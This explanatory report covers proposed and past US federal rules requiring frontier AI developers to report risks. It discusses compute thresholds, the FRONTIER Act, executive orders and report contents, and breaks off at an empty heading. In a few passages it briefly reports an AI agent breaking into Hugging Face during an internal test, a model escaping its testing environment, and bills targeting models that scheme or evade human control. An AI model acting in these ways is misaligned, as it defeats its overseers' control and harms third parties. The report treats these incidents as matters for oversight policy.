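# Federal AI Risk Reporting and the Role of Government Security Agencies in Testing AI Models

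## What federal law requires now, and how it came to this

Federal AI risk reporting means requiring companies that build the most capable AI models to tell the United States government what dangers those models pose. Most of these requirements are still only proposed. A risk report, in the broad sense, is any document, published or filed with an agency, in which a developer states a model's dangers and what the company has done about them. A second proposal is for the government to test the models itself. Much of that work would fall to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that gathers intelligence from foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems.

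As of December 4, 2026, no federal statute requires a developer of such models to file a risk report. That day, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that mandatory incident reporting and continuous independent evaluation were among the leading proposals in Congress, but that there was no clear consensus on which ideas could reach final legislation. Two days earlier, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described states as writing their own rules because there is no comprehensive federal law. The federal government does have two voluntary measures, an executive order that invites developers to submit models for testing and an accord that six technology executives signed with President Donald Trump in September.

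The National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, could still change this before the year ends. It has passed every year for half a century, so lawmakers like to attach other measures to it. Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared three AI measures for inclusion, all of which restrict the flow of advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China. The version that the House passed on July 22 contains an AI incident reporting program, but the program covers faults in AI that the Defense Department itself develops, buys or runs, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Neither article mentions a reporting duty for AI developers in general, though the final text could still include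 one.

### Models, compute and weights

Most of the proposals apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Capability is hard to define in law, so most bills instead use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the leading House bill, defines a foundation model as one that a developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model becomes a frontier model once its training compute, including any later fine-tuning, passes the threshold. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model.

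Engineers estimate the compute for a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) used on each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, just over 10^26. Compute is attractive as a legal test mainly because a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas nobody can measure what a model is capable of until it exists. But compute measures danger only indirectly, and the executive order now in force uses a classified test of hacking ability instead.

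Engineers call a model's trained parameters its weights. The weights are in effect the model, so anyone who copies them can run it on their own machines, beyond the developer's monitoring, and can often train away its safeguards. For this reason, nearly every reporting proposal covers how a company protects its weights, and most lists of reportable events include weight theft.

### Statutes, bills, drafts and orders

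A statute is a law that Congress has enacted, normally with the president's signature, and it can bind private companies directly. A bill is a proposed law that a member of Congress has formally introduced. It has a number and usually goes to a committee, but it binds nobody. A discussion draft is an earlier version that its sponsors circulate for comment and may never introduce.

News coverage often confuses the last two. In June, Cybersecurity Dive wrote that House members had "introduced legislation" when they had released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. A legal digest on Mondaq also used "introduces" in its summary, but explained further down that the sponsors had not formally introduced the bill and were still seeking comments.

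An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can impose duties on a private company only through a power that a statute already gives the executive branch, and a later president can cancel it by signing another order. Agencies also write rules, which have the force of law where a statute authorizes them. Usually an agency must first publish a proposed rule, which like a bill is not binding, and take public comments.

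These distinctions already matter in a dispute over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast observed in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the main federal attempts to override those laws over the past year have come from an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute." Meanwhile, state legislatures have enacted their own reporting duties.

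### The agencies

The Commerce Department promotes American industry and regulates exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security. It also houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates AI models by agreement with their developers and has no power to compel them. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. CAISI still has no statute of its own, but Roll Call reported that the draft Great American AI Act would give it one.

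The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. The June 2026 executive order uses that name and refers to the official over the NSA as the "Secretary of War." A bill from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly would have the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center write guidance for developers on protecting advanced models from foreign theft and sabotage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Introduce AI Security Readiness Act*. The bill would not require developers to report to the NSA.

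The Department of Homeland Security handles border security, disaster response and the protection of critical infrastructure. One of its agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defends civilian government networks and helps the operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems defend theirs. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies. The Energy Department maintains the nuclear arsenal and owns the national laboratories. Some senators want it to evaluate AI because those laboratories have supercomputers and weapons scientists. The June order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

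### The 2023 order and the rule that never took effect

The federal government once required developers to report. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The order relied on the Defense Production Act to bind private companies. That Korean War statute lets the president direct private industry for national defense. It is best known for its powers over production, such as moving government orders to the front of a factory's queue, but Section 705 also allows the government to demand records from companies. Willful refusal is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Commerce Department had long used Section 705 to survey defense suppliers.

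The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." The term covered large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that threaten national security or public safety. The order's examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A company had to describe its current and planned training runs and how it secured them, say who held the model weights and how it protected them, and provide the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, the company had to report whatever it had found on biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence events and the model's ability to copy itself.

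Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster whose machines sat in one data center, shared connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, but would take longer in practice because real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum.

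In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers, including on their safety tests. On September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule to make such reporting regular. Companies and individuals in the United States would have had to notify the bureau if they were conducting, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations or the acquisition of a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Notifications would have been due each quarter, by the fifteenth of April, July, October and January. In the proposal, the bureau raised the networking threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

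A company would have filed a short notification, after which the bureau would have sent it a questionnaire to answer within 30 days. As the order specified, the questions would have covered training and its security, custody of the weights, red-team results, and anything else bearing on the model's safety and reliability. A company that filed and then stopped all covered activity would have had to confirm this for the next seven quarters. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds at the time. The answers would have gone to the government under the confidentiality terms of the Defense Production Act, so the public would not ordinarily have seen them. Several current bills, by contrast, would require developers to publish at least part of what they report.

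Opponents argued that Congress had written the Act for shortages and mobilization, and that the order stretched it to cover general supervision of a software industry. Supporters said that section 705 is broadly worded, that the government had surveyed private industry under it for decades, and that the military could hardly plan around models it knew nothing about. The dispute had not reached a court when Trump, whose party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal the order, rescinded it through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend or undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

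The Commerce Department never made the proposed rule final, so no developer had to file quarterly reports under it. The rule rested on an old statute and a new executive order, and without the order nobody in the executive branch had a reason to finish it. Much of its content, including the 10^26 threshold, the questions about model weights and the interest in test results, reappears in bills now before Congress, some of which have Republican sponsors.

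### From repeal to Executive Order 14409

For about sixteen months after the repeal, federal policy on frontier models relied on voluntary arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that these agreements left out other frontier companies and did not provide for public reporting of the results. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which would make the Energy Department responsible for overseeing models trained using more than 10^26 operations. The risks it covers include loss of control and "scheming behavior," in which a model works covertly against the people who run it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal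 oversight into frontier AI*.

The administration changed its approach on June 2, 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order sets up voluntary testing of models with advanced hacking ability and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, saw the order as part of a continuing shift away from AI safety as the Biden order understood it, which included keeping a model's behavior in line with human values, and toward security against attack.

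Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judged that the order, though formally voluntary, exceeded any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry. That is hard to reconcile with 2023, when the government compelled reports under threat of criminal penalties. The judgment better fits the administration's other actions that June, when it also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access. It lifted the controls by the end of the month. No new statute authorized them, and members of both parties demanded to know their legal basis.

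Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. On July 23 they and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US HB9925* (2026). Under the draft, the Commerce Department's CAISI would certify the private bodies that audit developers. The FRONTIER Act would instead give that job, along with receiving incident reports, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

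Members introduced more bills in the autumn. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed reporting duties for the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the American AI Security Act on September 18 and introduced it on November 10. It would require NSA review of the models it covers. Gottheimer argued that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has circulated a broader draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act.

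| Instrument | Date | Sponsors | Receiving or testing agency | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed June 2, 2026 | President Trump | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | In force; voluntary for developers |
| Great American AI Act | Released June 4, 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Commerce Department (CAISI) | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and others | Commerce Department (new Under Secretary) | Bill in House committees; Trahan is revising it |
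| American AI Security Act | Introduced November 10, 2026 | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | NSA | Bill in House committees |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Introduced September 29, 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department | Bill in Senate committee |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, S. 5601 | Introduced September 29, 2026 | Banks (R), Gillibrand (D) | Defense Department | Bill in Senate committee |

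Every bill and draft in the table has sponsors from both parties, and none has reached a floor vote in either chamber. Other AI bills have moved further. On June 25, the House Science Committee approved ten, most of them unanimously, including one to give researchers access to computing power and another to have NIST write voluntary guidelines on federal data.

### The end of this Congress and the November election

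The current two-year Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Its sponsors may introduce the same text in the 120th Congress, but it gets a new number, starts again in committee and keeps none of its cosponsors. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and they would have to sign on again if the bill were reintroduced. Executive Order 14409 stays in force across Congresses until a president changes it.

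Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterm election of November 3. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and lead the Senate by 56 to 44. Democrats will therefore chair the committees that have held the reporting bills since their introduction. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

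With these majorities, Democrats can pass a bill in the House but cannot enact one alone. Most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so they would need four Republican votes there. (In July, Senate Democrats used the same rule to block debate on the defense bill, although the motion to begin debate won 50 votes to 46.) President Trump, who has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry," as the Associated Press put it, could also veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. A united Democratic party would therefore need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

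The change of control has already begun to alter the leading bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues cite a November Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her new version would expand incident reporting, leave stricter state laws in place and add disclosure duties where AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It may suit a Democratic House better, but it would lose its Republican co-author when any statute needs Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

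Other members are preparing their own proposals. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed a testing process under NIST. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state legislator, enters the House in January and wants federal transparency requirements with independently verified safety standards. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were revising a 2023 bill that would make companies legally responsible for mitigating the harms of their models, as WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Democrats also disagree about whether to create a special committee on AI, which some of the incoming chairs oppose because it would take away part of their jurisdiction.

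Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats look for ways to align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March. The aims the Associated Press lists from the framework are protecting children, restraining electricity prices, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and educating the public about AI, and they do not include reporting on catastrophic risk. The closest recommendation the Congressional Research Service cites from the framework is to "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry, so sponsors of a reporting law have little White House language to build on.

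## Which developers and models would be covered

Current proposals would cover developers and models based on the compute used to train a model, the size of the company, what the model can do, or whether the developer sells to the government. Some proposals combine two of these criteria.

### Training compute and company size

S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, uses only compute to determine which systems are covered, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Biometric Update described this threshold as deliberately high, to exclude routine commercial AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) applies to anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system above the threshold for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A developer is covered once it takes steps to start a training run, regardless of its revenue.

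The FRONTIER Act uses the same compute figure and then sorts developers by size. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the lowest tier has no financial minimum, so a frontier developer can be a company of any size. Two higher tiers depend on the company's finances over the preceding 36 months:

- A large frontier developer has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
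- A very large frontier developer has gross revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

A company must exceed both figures to enter a tier. Spending includes the cost of training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company records it in its accounts. The bill also counts the revenue and spending of affiliates, so a corporation could not keep its AI laboratory in a lower tier by placing it in a small subsidiary. The calculation starts again on the first day of each month. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives), each tier carries all the duties of the tiers below it.

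The June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), set its company-size thresholds by revenue alone. A company needed more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year to count as a frontier developer and more than $500 million to count as a large one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the draft added the revenue minimum for frontier developers to the approach in recent state laws. The FRONTIER Act removed that minimum and made spending a criterion for the higher tiers. The change matters for start-ups, which can spend billions of dollars of investors' money before they sell anything.

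The spending thresholds far exceed the cost of one training run. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. At that price, a company could train seven frontier models for less than $1 billion, although salaries, data and failed experiments would add substantially to the total. The lowest tier could therefore include companies that regularly train frontier models.

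### Capability and government contracts

A bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Commerce Department decide which models and developers to cover. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9477, introduced on June 25 and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with Moran as its only sponsor. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the department 180 days to write regulations that set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers that meet them. The department would have to give particular weight to whether a model can do what the bill makes reportable, such as evade human control or help someone build a biological weapon. It could also use compute as a threshold, because the bill allows thresholds other than capability.

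Senator Mark Warner's July proposal defines a frontier model by its capabilities. A model qualifies if it performs at a high level, or if someone could modify it to do so, on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety (U.S. Senate, 2026). The definition also covers systems that combine several models. A compute threshold for individual models could miss a dangerous system of this kind, since each component might fall below the threshold.

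Executive Order 14409 also covers models based on their capabilities, but its classified test measures only hacking. The American AI Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to write rules for what the bill calls "covered foundation models," in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, according to MeriTalk. MeriTalk gave no compute or revenue figure for deciding which models are covered. The NSA would review the models for capabilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

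A government contract is the narrowest basis for coverage. S. 5601, for example, would apply only to the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. The government has a strong claim to information about products its own forces depend on, and it already knows who its suppliers are. But a developer with no Pentagon business would have no duties under such a law, even if its models endangered the public, and a supplier could avoid the duties by giving up its Pentagon work.

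### Three invented developers

The examples below show how these tests differ. The companies and figures are invented, and the financial figures cover the past 36 months.

Alder is a research company with investors but almost no customers. It has earned $20 million, spent $2 billion on AI, and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Birch sells a popular assistant. It has earned $6 billion in fairly even amounts each year, spent $8 billion on AI, and trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. Cedar makes software for law firms and has earned $10 million. It downloaded and fine-tuned an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its weights. The developer used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the model, and Cedar's fine-tuning added 10^23.

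| Developer | FRONTIER Act | June draft | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Frontier developer: transparency reports and incident reports | No duties, because revenue is too low | Must take part in the Energy Department's testing program |
| Birch | Large frontier developer: Alder's duties, plus a published framework, yearly audits, registration and regular reports on internal use | Large frontier developer | Must take part in the testing program |
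| Cedar | Unclear; possibly the same duties as Alder | No duties, because revenue is too low | Must take part if its changes are substantial |

Alder's spending is twice the minimum for a large developer, but its revenue keeps it in the lowest tier. A frontier developer owes a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so Alder would not have to publish one if it used its model only internally. It would also not owe regular reports on internal use, which only large developers must submit. It would still have to report incidents such as the theft of its model's weights. A revenue minimum makes sense as protection for companies that cannot afford compliance, but spending alone would be a better test here because a company that has spent $2 billion can afford an audit.

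Birch exceeds the top tier's revenue threshold but is $2 billion below its spending threshold. It therefore needs yearly audits of whether it follows its own rules, but not a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether those rules are adequate. If Birch spends $350 million in each new month, and the months dropping out of the 36-month window had spending of $150 million each, its total rises by $200 million a month and reaches the $10 billion threshold after ten months. It would then generally have 90 days to hire an IVO.

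Whether Cedar is a frontier developer depends on how one reads a sentence in the FRONTIER Act. The bill counts the compute for "the original training run" together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." On a broad reading, Cedar's version is a frontier model with a total of 2.001 × 10^26 operations, and Cedar is a frontier developer because it did the last part of the training. On a narrow reading, Cedar has not trained a frontier model, since it supplied only one two-thousandth of the compute. The June draft supported the narrow reading more clearly, because it counted only the modifications that a model's developer made to that same model. It also had a revenue minimum that exempted companies as small as Cedar. That minimum is gone, so the ambiguity could affect every business that adapts a large open-weight model.

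The broad reading is useful when a model crosses the threshold only because a second company trains it further. If a base model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and a second company adds 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and no one is responsible for the resulting model unless the second company is. The second company may also be the only one American courts can easily reach if the base model came from abroad.

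The AI Incident Reporting Act takes a middle course by covering a company that substantially modifies a model if the Commerce Department determines that the change causes the model to meet a threshold. Cedar would probably be exempt if it only taught the model legal vocabulary, and covered if it removed the safeguards against weapons advice and this caused the model to meet a threshold. However, the wording should be corrected because it refers to modifying a "covered model," which by definition the department has already designated.

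### Compute as a measure of danger

The main objection to a compute threshold is that developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues, working with the research institute Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modeling had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that rate continued, the compute C needed after t months to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today would be:

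C = 10^26 × 2^(−t/8)

After two years, a developer could match today's frontier models using 1.25 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of the threshold. The figure would be about 4 × 10^24 at the fastest estimated rate of progress and 3 × 10^25 at the slowest, which is still well below the threshold. The estimate is based on how well models predicted text, in data that ends in 2023, so it is weak evidence about any particular dangerous skill.

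Distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also saves compute. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts the compute that went into a model and its later modifications, but does not mention the compute behind the outputs the model was trained on. Under the bill, an emergency order against a dangerous model would normally extend to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, but the reporting duties have no similar extension.

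The FRONTIER Act also has a gap for specialized models. It covers only foundation models, so a system trained only on genetic sequences would probably fall outside it, however much compute it used. The bill has no equivalent of the Biden order's lower threshold for biological models.

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept much of this and still argue that a new danger usually appears first in the largest models, because the leading developers also benefit from better methods and combine them with more compute. By the time a smaller company can reproduce a capability cheaply, the government should already have learned about it from reports on the larger model. Auditors can also check a compute figure against records of chip use. These are good reasons to use compute to decide who must report first, but weaker reasons to exempt everyone below the threshold, since the government cannot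 learn from a warning about one company's model how another company protects a model with the same abilities.

The FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the threshold's compute, revenue and spending figures by regulation, but not lower them. The bill instructs this official to aim for levels that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances would often be a reason to lower the compute figure, which the bill would not allow.

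One argument for allowing only increases is that more ordinary models will exceed any fixed threshold as chips become cheaper. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Without increases, the law would gradually extend to models far behind the frontier. The restriction also prevents an agency from bringing small companies and universities under the law without a vote in Congress. But better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation, and keeping those models covered would require a lower threshold. Congress would have to pass another law to set one.

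S. 2938 has a similar limitation. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Biometric Update noted that it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. That requires both chambers and normally the president's signature, so changing the definition would be little easier than passing a statute. The bill does require the secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including ways to keep the rules effective as algorithms improve.

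If the federal threshold is set too high, a model could be left with no federal or state reporting duties. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. This ban would apply even to developers below the federal threshold, because its definition of a developer has no compute or revenue minimum.

Outsiders do not know exactly how many developers exceed 10^26 operations today, because most do not disclose their training compute. The Commerce Department's estimate of zero to 15 companies dates from September 2024. The FRONTIER Act would improve on that estimate by requiring the Under Secretary to publish a list of registered large developers, though companies like Alder would not appear on it.

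### Capability tests and secret benchmarks

A capability threshold can cover dangerous models that were cheap to train, because it ignores how the developer trained them. But someone must test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department could demand records from "any developer or other person subject to this section," which may well exclude a developer whose model the department has not yet designated. In that case, the department would depend on published results, voluntary testing and whatever the developer chose to tell it.

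Using the same capabilities to decide coverage and to trigger reports is also somewhat circular. If the department designates a model because it can help with cyberattacks, a later report of that ability adds little. If the developer discovers the ability in a model that the department has not designated, the duty to report may not apply, even though that is when the government most needs the information. Developers also have a reason not to test too thoroughly when a high score brings new obligations.

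Supporters of capability thresholds can point out that leading developers already test for dangerous abilities before release, so the department would usually have some information to start with. Moran's office also emphasizes consultation. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the department would work out the thresholds with developers, academic researchers, cybersecurity experts and national security officials. Consultation should produce better tests, but it does not give the department access to an untested model. A law could solve this by requiring developers to test models above a compute threshold and placing heavier duties on those whose models reach a capability threshold. Moran's wording would allow part of this, because the department could designate models by compute first.

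Warner's definition includes models that someone "could" modify to be dangerous. This is sensible for open-weight models, whose safeguards users can often remove. But the definition does not limit how much work the modification may take, so a literal reading might cover almost any capable model. A developer would need regulations or official guidance to know whether its models were covered.

The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409 makes the uncertainty worse. Developers cannot see the test or the passing score, so they cannot work out whether a model is covered and may have to ask the government. The argument for secrecy is that foreign intelligence services could learn from a public benchmark which hacking skills the United States considers most serious, and developers could train models to stay just below the cutoff. Secrecy also does developers fairly little harm while participation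 is voluntary, because a wrong guess brings no penalty. It would be much harder to defend in a statute with fines, because the government cannot reasonably punish a company without first giving it fair notice of what the law requires.

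## What a risk report must contain

The FRONTIER Act, still a bill in committee, would require a developer to produce up to three kinds of document about catastrophic risk. A frontier AI framework sets out the rules a company follows for all its frontier models. A transparency report describes one model and comes out when the company releases that model. A confidential summary for the Commerce Department covers risks from the company's own use of its models, including unreleased models. The table is based on section 4 of the text that Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House.

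| | Frontier AI framework | Transparency report | Internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| When | Within a year of enactment, or 90 days after a company becomes large, whichever is later | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Every three months, unless the company and the Under Secretary agree on another schedule |
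| Who sees it | The public, with redactions; the Under Secretary gets the full text | The public, with redactions; the Under Secretary gets the full text | The Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who ask to receive such reports |

A breach in July 2026 illustrates the difference. OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test, an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The test used an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If the FRONTIER Act had been in full effect, the public could have read OpenAI's framework but not necessarily a transparency report on that model, which is required only once a model is deployed. Any assessment of the risks from using the model internally would have gone to the Commerce Department in confidence.

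### The frontier AI framework

A framework centers on a procedure for deciding what to do with a model. The company states its risk thresholds, the points at which it treats a model's abilities as potentially catastrophic. It explains how it checks models against those thresholds and how it uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. It also describes how it uses outside parties to assess how likely a model is to exceed a threshold and how well the safeguards work.

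The other required items concern the company's general practices. The company must explain how it protects unpublished weights from theft and tampering, identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and draws on widely accepted standards. It must also explain how management makes sure that staff follow the framework, and what would prompt the company to update the document.

A large developer would have to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so breaking its own rules would also break the law. This gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that pledges to stop work on a model at a particular test score takes on a legal risk that it could avoid with a vaguer pledge.

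Companies would have to review their frameworks at least once a year and publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change. Section 4 does not require them to get permission first, so a company could loosen a threshold, release a model under the looser threshold, and explain the change afterwards.

### The transparency report

Deploying a model triggers a transparency report. A company deploys a model when it makes it available for others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Sharing a model mainly so that someone else can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a company could send a model to outside testers before publishing the report.

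Much of the report is ordinary product information: the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, any restrictions on it, and a way to contact the company. The company must also describe each assessment of catastrophic risk it carried out under its framework, give the results, state how far it relied on third parties, and list any other steps it took under the framework. It must supply this information in a machine-readable format, which would help outsiders check and compare claims about many models.

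The smallest developers could omit catastrophic risk almost entirely from their reports. The bill calls for assessments conducted "pursuant to the frontier AI framework at issue," but only large frontier developers must have a framework. Alder, the invented research company with almost no customers, could publish a complete report on its model's languages and intended uses without assessing whether the model can help build a weapon. Congress could close this gap by requiring every frontier developer to do a basic assessment, even if it exempted small companies from writing a full framework.

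A company would also need a new report after a "substantial modification," which the bill defines as a significant change in how the company deploys a model, if that change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Examples are releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model, and adding a feature. The definition does not clearly cover further training that makes a model more capable while customers keep using it in the same way. Such a model might count as "new," but the bill does not define that word. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for substantial modifications, which could resolve some of this uncertainty.

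The bill allows a company to delay publishing its report if it deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security. For example, a company might give a model with strong hacking skills to a few power grid operators so that they can repair their systems first. It would have to send its report to the Under Secretary no later than that deployment, and publish the report once it deploys the model without such obligations. The bill sets no limit on the delay, so a model that is only ever deployed confidentially might never have a public report.

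### The confidential summary of internal use

Developers can use a model to write code, run experiments or operate computer systems long before they sell access to it. The FRONTIER Act would therefore require large developers to send the Under Secretary "a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks" from internal use. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, is the sponsors' summary of their earlier June draft. It describes a framework that covers decisions on internal deployment but does not mention regular reports on internal deployment.

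The bill lists eleven items for the transparency report but none for the internal-use summary. A company might meet the summary requirement with a page of general assurances. The Under Secretary could write rules on the approach and format, but would not have to. The bill also does not define "internal use", so a company could dispute whether the term includes tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

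The Commerce Department would have to review every summary and restrict access to staff with a specific need to see it. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the summaries. Congress might not see them, because the annual report the bill requires for lawmakers covers only critical safety incidents, in anonymized and aggregated form.

This secrecy fits poorly with one of the sponsors' arguments for the bill. In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, described a model's escape from its developer's testing environment that week as "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Under the bill, the developer would report such an incident confidentially, as it would its internal-use summaries. Keeping the details of an escape from attackers is reasonable, but it does not require withholding a short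 public account once the developer has fixed the weakness.

### Senator Blackburn's draft

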